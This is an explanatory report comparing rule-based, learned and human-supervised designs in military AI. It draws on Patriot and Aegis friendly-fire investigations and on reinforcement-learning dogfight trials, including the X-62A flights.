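# Rule-based, human-supervised and learned designs for dual-use military AI

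## The three designs and the question between them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in images, steer aircraft and missiles, rank possible targets, schedule repairs and search documents. Much of this technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Software that finds trucks in an aerial photograph can serve a traffic survey or an artillery unit. The automatic emergency brake in a car and the close-range gun on a warship both depend on an estimate of whether an approaching object will hit.

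Developers can produce that estimate by writing the procedure themselves or by collecting examples and letting a training process find a procedure that fits them. They and the armed force that will use the system must also decide whether a person has to approve the machine's next action. Much of the argument about military AI concerns these choices, because each can lead to a different kind of mistake.

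A rule-based system is software that follows instructions, models and thresholds that people wrote. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, often millions of them, that a training process has adjusted using data or trial and error. Neural networks are the most common example. Human supervision means a person approves the system's actions, or watches them and can stop them.

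### One approaching object

Suppose a ship's radar picks up something flying towards the ship. Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that serves as a last defence against missiles, handles this case by rules. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey of 381 systems by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out the three tests in the gun's control software. Is the distance to the object shrinking? Does its predicted path end at the ship? How fast is it moving? The gun engages only if

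distance is shrinking AND path meets the ship AND v_min ≤ speed ≤ v_max,

and the crew can adjust the two speed limits by hand.

To write such a rule, the builder needs sound physics and a good idea of how fast anti-ship missiles fly, but doesn't need a collection of examples. Anyone who knows the limits can work out beforehand how the gun will respond to a target on a given course and speed, and testers can check this by flying targets just inside and just outside the limits.

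The rule doesn't test what the object is, so a missile slower than the lower limit gets through, and a friendly jet that dives at the ship at a speed within the limits meets every condition. Operators of air-defence systems reduce the risk to civilian and friendly aircraft by loading their flight paths into the system. Many missile-defence systems also send out a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer. But as SIPRI points out, IFF can only confirm a friend. An aircraft that doesn't answer might be an enemy or a friend with a broken set. Guns of the Phalanx type also seldom carry IFF.

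Rules can be more complex than this. SIPRI gives the example of the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile. Its software uses a model of the world and a function that scores possible outcomes to find the quickest and most energy-efficient route to the target. Such software can handle situations that nobody listed in advance, but it still counts as rule-based as long as people wrote the model and the scoring function.

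A developer who took the learned route would drop the three tests and instead gather thousands of radar tracks or camera images, which people would label as missiles, fighters, airliners or gulls. A training program would then adjust the model's parameters little by little until its outputs matched the labels as often as possible. Given a new object, the finished model returns a score, say 0.93 for "missile", and the alarm sounds if the score passes a threshold. A person usually picks the threshold, so the design still contains one hand-written rule. The developer needs a lot of labelled data but doesn't have to spell out what distinguishes a missile from a gull.

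Learned systems typically fail through distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the conditions it meets in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model, trained in forests, that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious case, in which developers train a model on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe, and its performance drops in the tropics even though the training data covered them. Such failures can pass unnoticed because the model may report high confidence even when it is wrong. An enemy also has every reason to look for small changes to an input that cause errors. In one experiment that SIPRI cites, researchers changed a picture of a lion in ways invisible to the human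 eye, and vision software labelled it a library.

A trained officer looking at the same radar track may know that an airliner took off ten minutes ago, or that a friendly squadron is due back, without anyone having put that knowledge into a rule or a data set. The builder must instead supply trained staff, a display they can read under pressure, and enough time to read it.

People make errors of their own. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that it can lead a decision-maker to passively approve whatever the software recommends. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output even when it deserves trust. People also sometimes misread a correct display. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down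 an airliner that the ship's combat system had, by SIPRI's account, accurately reported as climbing.

### Supervision as a separate choice

The officer in this example relies on a program that has already turned radar echoes into a track on a screen. That program runs on rules or on learned parameters, and a person can supervise either kind. The choice among the three designs therefore combines two questions, whether the program uses rules or learned parameters and whether a person supervises it.

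A system with a human in the loop cannot take the consequential action until a person approves it. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can intervene, engineers say the human is out of the loop.

Two further terms describe what the machine is for. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, a definition close to the wording of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends while a person decides. For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. A weapon that misidentifies a target may strike it at once, whereas a misidentification by a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on it. Diplomats long concentrated on autonomous weapons, but since 2023, according to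 SIPRI, their discussions have widened to include decision support.

The definition of an autonomous weapon does not specify how its software is made. Blanchard and Bruun note that such a weapon need not use AI at all and that landmines sometimes count as one. The wording that a group of government experts at the United Nations adopted in September 2026 does not specify how the software is made either. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system", according to Aurel Sari's post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

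Crossing the two choices gives a grid, and a real system sits in each cell.

| | A person approves each action | A person watches and can stop it | No person steps in during the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Iron Dome, in its approval mode | Phalanx | Trophy |
| Learned | Gospel | Centaur | Cheongeom |

Iron Dome, an Israeli defence against rockets and missiles, estimates where an incoming rocket will land and, from that, whether intercepting it is worthwhile. In approval mode, an operator must authorise the launch. SIPRI infers that Phalanx probably fires under supervision as standard, because it is a last line of defence. Trophy protects Israeli tanks against anti-tank missiles. The crew can switch it off but have no time to judge individual interceptions. SIPRI cites an estimate that a protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only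 if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, 10 metres is enough.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes all three systems in the lower row. Gospel is an Israeli decision-support system that processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings and other infrastructure as targets. Israel says that a person must approve every strike. Gospel's place in the learned row is the least certain in the grid, because outsiders know little about how it works and Israel has likened it to a glorified Excel sheet. Centaur, from the German company Helsing, took full control of a Gripen E fighter, with a person on board to supervise, in a test against a second, piloted Gripen. Its developers built it by reinforcement learning, which trains a controller through trial and error to maximise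 a numerical reward. Cheongeom is a South Korean anti-tank missile whose image-recognition model, trained on more than 800,000 frames, can lock on to fixed targets without the operator in an emergency.

A system can move between these cells or span several. An air-defence battery moves between the first two columns when its crew changes the mode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the same point about loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to attack, and so distrust "human-in-the-loop" as a label for a whole weapon. One product can also combine rows. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir that uses all three designs. Learned vision models detect vehicles in satellite images, rules written by the user determine when to send an alert, and an analyst reads it.

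So it makes more sense to classify functions than machines. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) propose classifying them by the steps of an attack in American doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The step matters as much as the degree of autonomy. They think software that tracks a vehicle a soldier has already identified raises far fewer worries than software that finds the vehicle and then reports it to the soldier.

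### An older distinction

Ten years ago, people usually distinguished between "automated" and "autonomous" machines. In Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), the engineer M. L. Cummings argued that computers can outperform people at some tasks that require skill or rule-following, while people do better at tasks that require judgement under uncertainty. For a pilot, flying level takes skill, working through the checklist for an engine fire means following rules, and landing an airliner on the Hudson River, as a US Airways captain did in 2009, takes judgement. The version of the text in Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) defines an automated system as one that reasons by if–then–else rules and always gives the same output for the same input, and an autonomous system as one that reasons probabilistically and may behave differently each time.

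Cummings's distinction between automated and autonomous systems is now best read as history. Phalanx would be automated on Cummings's test, yet it selects and engages targets by itself, which is what "autonomous" means in current definitions of weapons. Repeatability does not separate hand-written from trained software either. Hand-written programs can choose at random, as in SIPRI's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at an obstacle, and a trained network with fixed parameters will ordinarily give the same answer to the same image. Lundgren and Wood drop the sharp line and treat autonomy as a sliding scale. Some of the evidence is also dated. Cummings cited an image-recognition program that was right 15.8 per cent of the time across some 22,000 categories, and wrote that no operational system could yet reason beyond the level of rules. The observation that uncertainty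 makes a task hard to automate has held up better.

### What speaks for each design

The argument for rules is that people can predict and test them. But they are predictable partly because of where armed forces use them. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, observes that pre-programmed weapons usually work against specific kinds of target in uncluttered surroundings. The sky over the open sea is one example. A city street is more cluttered, and SIPRI doubts that any programmer could write a model that captures every combination of events there, so sooner or later a case will arise that the rules do not cover.

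Learned models do better in messy scenes because nobody has to describe the scene in advance. But nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its parameters. Testers can only sample its behaviour, and the sample may not resemble what happens in war. Wood and colleagues raise this doubt about Cheongeom. Its 800,000 training frames would last a little over nine hours as film at 24 frames a second, and they ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the crews of the vehicles it hits. The comparison is rough because, as they partly concede, a model learns more from well-chosen still images than from consecutive frames of film. It would be more useful to know how varied the images are.

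A human supervisor adds judgement and can be held legally responsible. But supervision takes time and attention, and air defence allows little of either. The British Rapier system needed six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Wood and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as learned systems speed up combat and commanders come to see the supervisor as the bottleneck.

### Against speaking of "AI"

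None of these arguments is about AI in general, and Wood and colleagues think that people who debate the subject should, as far as possible, stop using the word. They go through military systems one kind at a time and ask which familiar criticisms apply. Clearview AI's face-recognition software, which the company has offered to Ukraine, may well work worse for some ethnic groups. That worry hardly applies to Primer's software for intercepted Russian radio traffic, where the danger is that the model will flag a harmless local expression as suspect. Automation bias is a serious objection to a system that recommends targets to an officer, while reliability is the main concern for a missile that flies its last seconds without human control. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon search tool built on a language model (a learned system trained on large amounts of text), mostly retrieves policy documents and writes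 little text, so much of the usual complaint that such models make things up doesn't apply to it. A regulation aimed at "military AI" would have to treat all of these systems alike.

The warning is sound, but some criticisms do apply across a whole row or column of the grid. Wood and colleagues themselves raise brittleness, the sudden loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, against both target-recommendation software and missiles, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues find the same weakness in learned systems on land, at sea and in the air. Distribution shift threatens every system in the lower row, whether or not a human supervises it. Anyone supervising a system in the first column is exposed to automation bias, including an officer who approves launches for Iron Dome, whose software is entirely rule-based.

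## Patriot and Aegis: rule-based air defence under human supervision

Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted defence against aircraft and missiles, and Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers, entered service in the 1980s. Both use rules written by people to classify what their radars detect, and crews supervise the firing. Patriot crews have stopped missiles in combat, but they have also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and an Aegis crew shot down an Iranian airliner. Official investigators examined all three cases in enough detail to separate what the software did from what people did.

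### From radar echo to launch

A radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and the computer combines the measurements into a track with a speed, course and altitude. The system also sends the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The computer then compares the track and the reply, or lack of one, with written criteria. According to MIT Technology Review, a screen in Patriot's control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons.

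The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reproduces some of the rules that were running on the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes. One of them relabelled an unidentified aircraft as "assumed enemy" if

range ≥ 30 miles AND altitude ≥ 55,000 ft AND 1,150 ≤ speed ≤ 2,200 knots.

The rule describes an object that is very high and very fast, though censors blacked out the upper limits on range and altitude. The airliner was neither very high nor very fast, and an operator entered its identity by hand.

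In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist, later at the Army Research Laboratory. What happens after classification depends on the system's mode. The semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while the automatic mode puts the human on the loop. In both modes, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's engineers took the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard's designers expected it to be used at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where a mistaken launch would have been a minor concern. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley found in early studies that the logic was too brittle for use against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

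### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The aircraft, the second of a pair, had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's account of the sequence of events.

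The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Patriot's software recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. However, tighter criteria might have missed an unexpected type of missile.

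An IFF reply would have prevented the classification. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado didn't reply. Ground staff had checked its transponder before the engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that triggers no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. Those codes would not have helped if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

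The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone.

According to the British account, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains the difference. The time available matters because the board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have looked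 dangerous to a crew that believed a missile was heading for its own radar.

The Ministry of Defence says Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They drilled on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow all the aircraft around them had weakened. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired on the Tornado in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

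### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. By Hawley's account, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This did not require changing the software.

Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no missile there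 and homed in on one of the F/A-18s, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account on two points. According to the summary, operators mistook the real aircraft for a missile, whereas Hawley describes a false track. The summary also states that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas Hawley describes a misunderstood order. The second difference may be smaller than it looks, because with the batteries in automatic mode an order to get ready amounted to an order to fire.

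According to the summary, a second battery, nearer the front, also reported the missile and believed that it was the target itself. Each report made the operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. But two radars of the same type running the same classification rules can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

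An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### What changed afterwards

The US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, immediately barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, and Iraq happened to launch no more that needed stopping. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

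Other changes took longer. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended an IFF check after take-off for every aircraft and a cockpit warning in the Tornado for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that classifies and correlates tracks better. The Army also tested a larger control centre, because it no longer thought that two people in a van could run an engagement. Instructors began teaching crews how to query the system for the basis of a track's classification.

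It is doubtful that these changes helped much. When the Army tested the new software and control centre in 2006, Hawley again found that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were "all-too-frequent". Eleven years later he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had recorded its own data and most of the operators' button presses, so investigators could compare the system's data with the crew's actions.

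| Time (GMT) | Range in nautical miles | What Aegis held | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft, IFF code 6760 | An operator enters "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft, code 6760 | An operator reads a military IFF code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | about 7,000 ft | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out "possible" commercial aircraft |
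| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire; warnings go unanswered |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 | 11,000 to 12,000 ft | An operator begins to report falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 12 to 8 | 12,370 ft, rising to 13,500 ft | The captain turns the firing key |

The first label came from a standing task-force order that required ships to identify every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". This rule was far broader than the software's own, which an airliner flying at 380 knots could never have met. The general in charge of Central Command afterwards ordered a correction to the standing order.

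The F-14 identification came from a separate IFF display. To query an aircraft, the operator had to set a range zone by hand, and the zone did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator had set it over the airfield. The commander of Central Command thought it plausible that a military aircraft on the ground there had answered, though nobody could verify the source of the signal. Aegis recorded only 6760, a code in a mode that airliners use, though warplanes can use it too. But "F-14" had already gone out over the ship's internal voice circuits, and someone typed it beside the track on the large screens.

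The false altitude reports are harder to explain. The petty officer who kept making them was at a console that showed the aircraft climbing. Medical experts suggested that stress had led the petty officer to see what an attack should look like. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was busy with the gunboats, and the large displays could not show altitude in real time. The commander of Central Command thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had very little time left.

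Crowe repeated the mistake after the engagement, saying in his first public statement that the plane had been diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed this out after the investigators had read the tapes. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the changes that followed included new displays for critical information and psychological tests for Aegis operators.

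### Did the crew overrule the machine?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the Vincennes to illustrate algorithm aversion, claiming that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Department of Defense investigation doesn't support this claim. In endorsing the report, Crowe noted that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable" of identifying types of aircraft, a judgement left to people. The system had the aircraft's correct altitude, speed and IFF code, but operators had supplied every identity attached to the track. Crowe even thought that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14.

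The crew failed to use correct measurements. They did not reject a correct assessment from the system, because it had not given them one. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the adviser distrusted the display. He trusted his colleagues, so he didn't consult it.

In both cases the crew settled on a label before anyone compared it with the track's behaviour. Checking the Tornado's label would have meant waiting for its flight path to change, whereas the Vincennes crew could have seen from one number that the aircraft was climbing. The two cases are often paired as examples of too much trust in a machine and too little. This is accurate as a description of how the crews treated information, since the Patriot crew accepted a wrong label and the Vincennes crew ignored correct numbers. It is weaker as a claim about their attitudes to machines, at least for the Vincennes. Experiments can measure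 how often people over-trust machine advice, but that rate cannot be worked out from three accidents.

Better displays and decades of experience have not ended such errors. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy has since released a summary of its findings. Houthi drones and anti-ship missiles had arrived earlier than the crew expected, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some systemic. With so many causes, the case does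 little to show whether the rules or the people were the weaker part.

### How predictable were the rules?

People who prefer rule-based weapons say that these weapons behave predictably. The Tornado case supports them in one sense, because Patriot's software would produce the same wrong label every time it was given the same flight path and no transponder reply. A test flight of a Tornado on that approach with its IFF switched off would have revealed the fault.

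The software's developers did not control a transponder's power supply, interference between radars, or a commander who put the launchers on standby and left the mode on automatic. Each component may have done what its designers intended, but the combination still killed a pilot. The code itself can also be wrong. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 Americans in their barracks. A 1992 report by Congress's auditors, quoted in The Register (2004), blamed a software problem in the weapons control computer.

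Numbers add to the difficulty. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days against nine engagements of enemy missiles, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Let N be the number of friendly sorties, f the chance that a sortie ends with Patriot firing at it, and M the number of enemy missiles engaged. The share of engagements directed at friends is then

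fN / (fN + M).

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties put f at roughly 1 in 20,000, but the two aircraft still made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets, the other nine being missiles. Cutting that share to 1 per cent with the same nine missiles would have required an f of about 1 in 450,000. Counting by sortie is crude, since many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several, but it shows why a rule that works well in a test can do badly in a crowded sky. A missing IFF reply was also weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, since the board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

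Some people predicted the accidents. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and crew training never included the warnings. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Hawley had described the general danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. His later view is that specialists can foresee the kinds of error an automated system will lead to, but not when or how often they will happen. This is less predictability than is usually claimed for rules, but it still helps testers decide where to look.

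### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of these systems first cite Patriot's missile defence in 2003, which the Defense Science Board judged a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight certain interceptions and one probable one, and none of the missiles caused any damage or loss of life. Crews left another six missiles alone because of where the system predicted they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The board conceded that the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so the result doesn't guarantee the same success against a harder target.

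The stronger argument for automatic fire is the lack of time. Even Hawley, who has spent much of his career warning about Patriot, thinks that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step. When many missiles arrive together, operators who insist on close control could be overwhelmed. He accepts automatic fire in that case but objects to it where many friendly aircraft are flying and the crew has not learned when to doubt the system. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the regulations require.

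He also doubts that training can fully solve the problem. The general who commissioned the Army's study described the supervisor's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. A supervisor has to stay alert through long stretches when the machine is right, then recognise the rare error and act within seconds.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also expected crews in future wars to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave them the least time to use that control when they most needed it.

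## Learned against hand-written controllers in dogfights, drone races and driving

No learned system has done the same job as Patriot or Aegis, so their accidents cannot show whether one would have done better. Vehicle control allows a closer comparison. Researchers have tested learned and hand-written controllers in the same simulated fighter, on the same racing drone and in the same recorded city traffic, and compared wins, crashes and lap times. The learned controllers won the dogfights and drone races but at first did worse than the hand-written ones at driving.

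### How reinforcement learning trains a controller

The controller receives a state, which is a list of numbers describing the situation, and responds with an action. A simulator works out what happens next and returns a new state and a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The mapping from states to actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters over many simulated attempts. As Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, define the goal, the best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

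E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count more than later ones.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe a controller of this kind that the defence company Lockheed Martin built to fly a simulated F-16. Its state included the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. Its actions were the settings of the throttle and the stick and rudder controls, 50 times per simulated second. The simulator counted a hit whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the nose, with damage per second of

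(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

where d is the distance in feet. Firing from close range therefore paid best.

An untrained controller almost never gets its nose onto a turning opponent, so it would earn no reward and have nothing to learn from. Discounting makes this worse because, with Lockheed's γ of 0.99, a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. The team therefore added smaller rewards for pointing at the opponent and closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low or overshooting. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays, and the engineers reworked the rewards until the behaviour looked right. A learned controller can thus contain a good deal of human judgement, which enters through the rewards rather than through hand-written instructions.

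Lockheed trained three policies this way, each taking up to a month. One manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent that the opponent could not escape. The other two attacked from any angle, with different levels of risk. A fourth network selected among the three policies ten times a second.

The team also found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics chips. The difference recurred 50 times a second, which was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting off the extra decimals. So fixed parameters do not guarantee identical behaviour when small differences can build up.

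### How hand-written controllers work

The oldest method is the PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, which corrects errors. If an aircraft is below its intended altitude, the controller pulls up in proportion to the error, and also adjusts for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built simple dogfighters on top of such a controller. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programmers divided the fight into a handful of cases by distance and angle and tuned a command for each. For instance, if the target was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose, the aircraft flew straight at it at full speed. A more advanced version chose between strategies and could brake hard to make an opponent closing in from behind overshoot.

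Writing such behaviour is slow because programmers interview experts, build a model from the answers and then turn the model into code. Gorton and colleagues warn that knowledge can get lost at each step.

Optimal control requires less foresight from the programmer. In its most common form, model predictive control, engineers write equations for how the vehicle moves and choose a quantity to minimise, such as distance from a planned path. The computer calculates the sequence of commands that would minimise that quantity over a short period ahead, carries out only the first command and then repeats the calculation. Like the Meteor missile's route-finding software, this counts as rule-based.

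### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) chose eight teams to build software that could win a close-range gunfight between two simulated F-16s. Their methods ranged from hand-written expert systems through hybrids of the two to pure machine learning. The teams first fought opponents built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and then, in August 2020, each other.

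| Match, August 2020 | Kills |
|---|---|
| Heron Systems against Aurora (semi-final) | 17 to 2 |
| Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI (semi-final) | 13 to 2 |
| Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin (final) | 16 to 4 |
| Heron Systems against an F-16 pilot | 5 to 0 |

Both finalists had trained their controllers with reinforcement learning. Lockheed's controller also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5 to 0, according to Pope and colleagues. The teams differed in staff and computing power as well as in method, so the tournament was not a controlled comparison. APL's own opponents allow a slightly better-controlled comparison, because the same laboratory built them all. APL rated its best scripted dogfighter as equivalent to a novice pilot and its best learned one, trained only against copies of itself, as equivalent to an expert.

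The victory over the pilot is less impressive than it looks from the score. Heron's software won mostly with quick, very accurate shots as the two aircraft met head-on. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the software had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The simulator's scoring also encouraged head-on attacks, because a hit from the front counted as much as one from behind. In the fifth fight the pilot survived the early passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of his opponent's plane of motion, but he still lost.

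At every step, the software also received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without sensor noise, which DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information". APL designed the pilot's virtual-reality display to give matching information, but the pilot still had to read it and react.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022 DARPA and the Air Force moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL as the developers whose software flew it. At first the software used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The programme manager reported some differences from the simulator but no major problems.

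The X-62A, a modified F-16, combined learned tactics with a conventional flight-control system and human supervision. An F-16 is unstable by design, so its flight-control computer constantly corrects it. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the learned controllers operated the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would, and left the control surfaces to that computer.

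The programme made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots on board never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won, so the flights are evidence about safe control but not about fighting skill.

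Over the 21 flights the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They often made changes overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited this pace to the aircraft's safety trip system, which let the team fly updated software within hours without raising new airworthiness questions. But frequent changes make the safety record weaker evidence. Even if the software had stayed the same, a fault that occurs on 13 per cent of flights would have about a 1 in 20 chance of not occurring in 21 flights.

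By May 2024 the Air Force trusted the system enough to let it fly the service's civilian head, Frank Kendall. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes the jet pursuing a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour.

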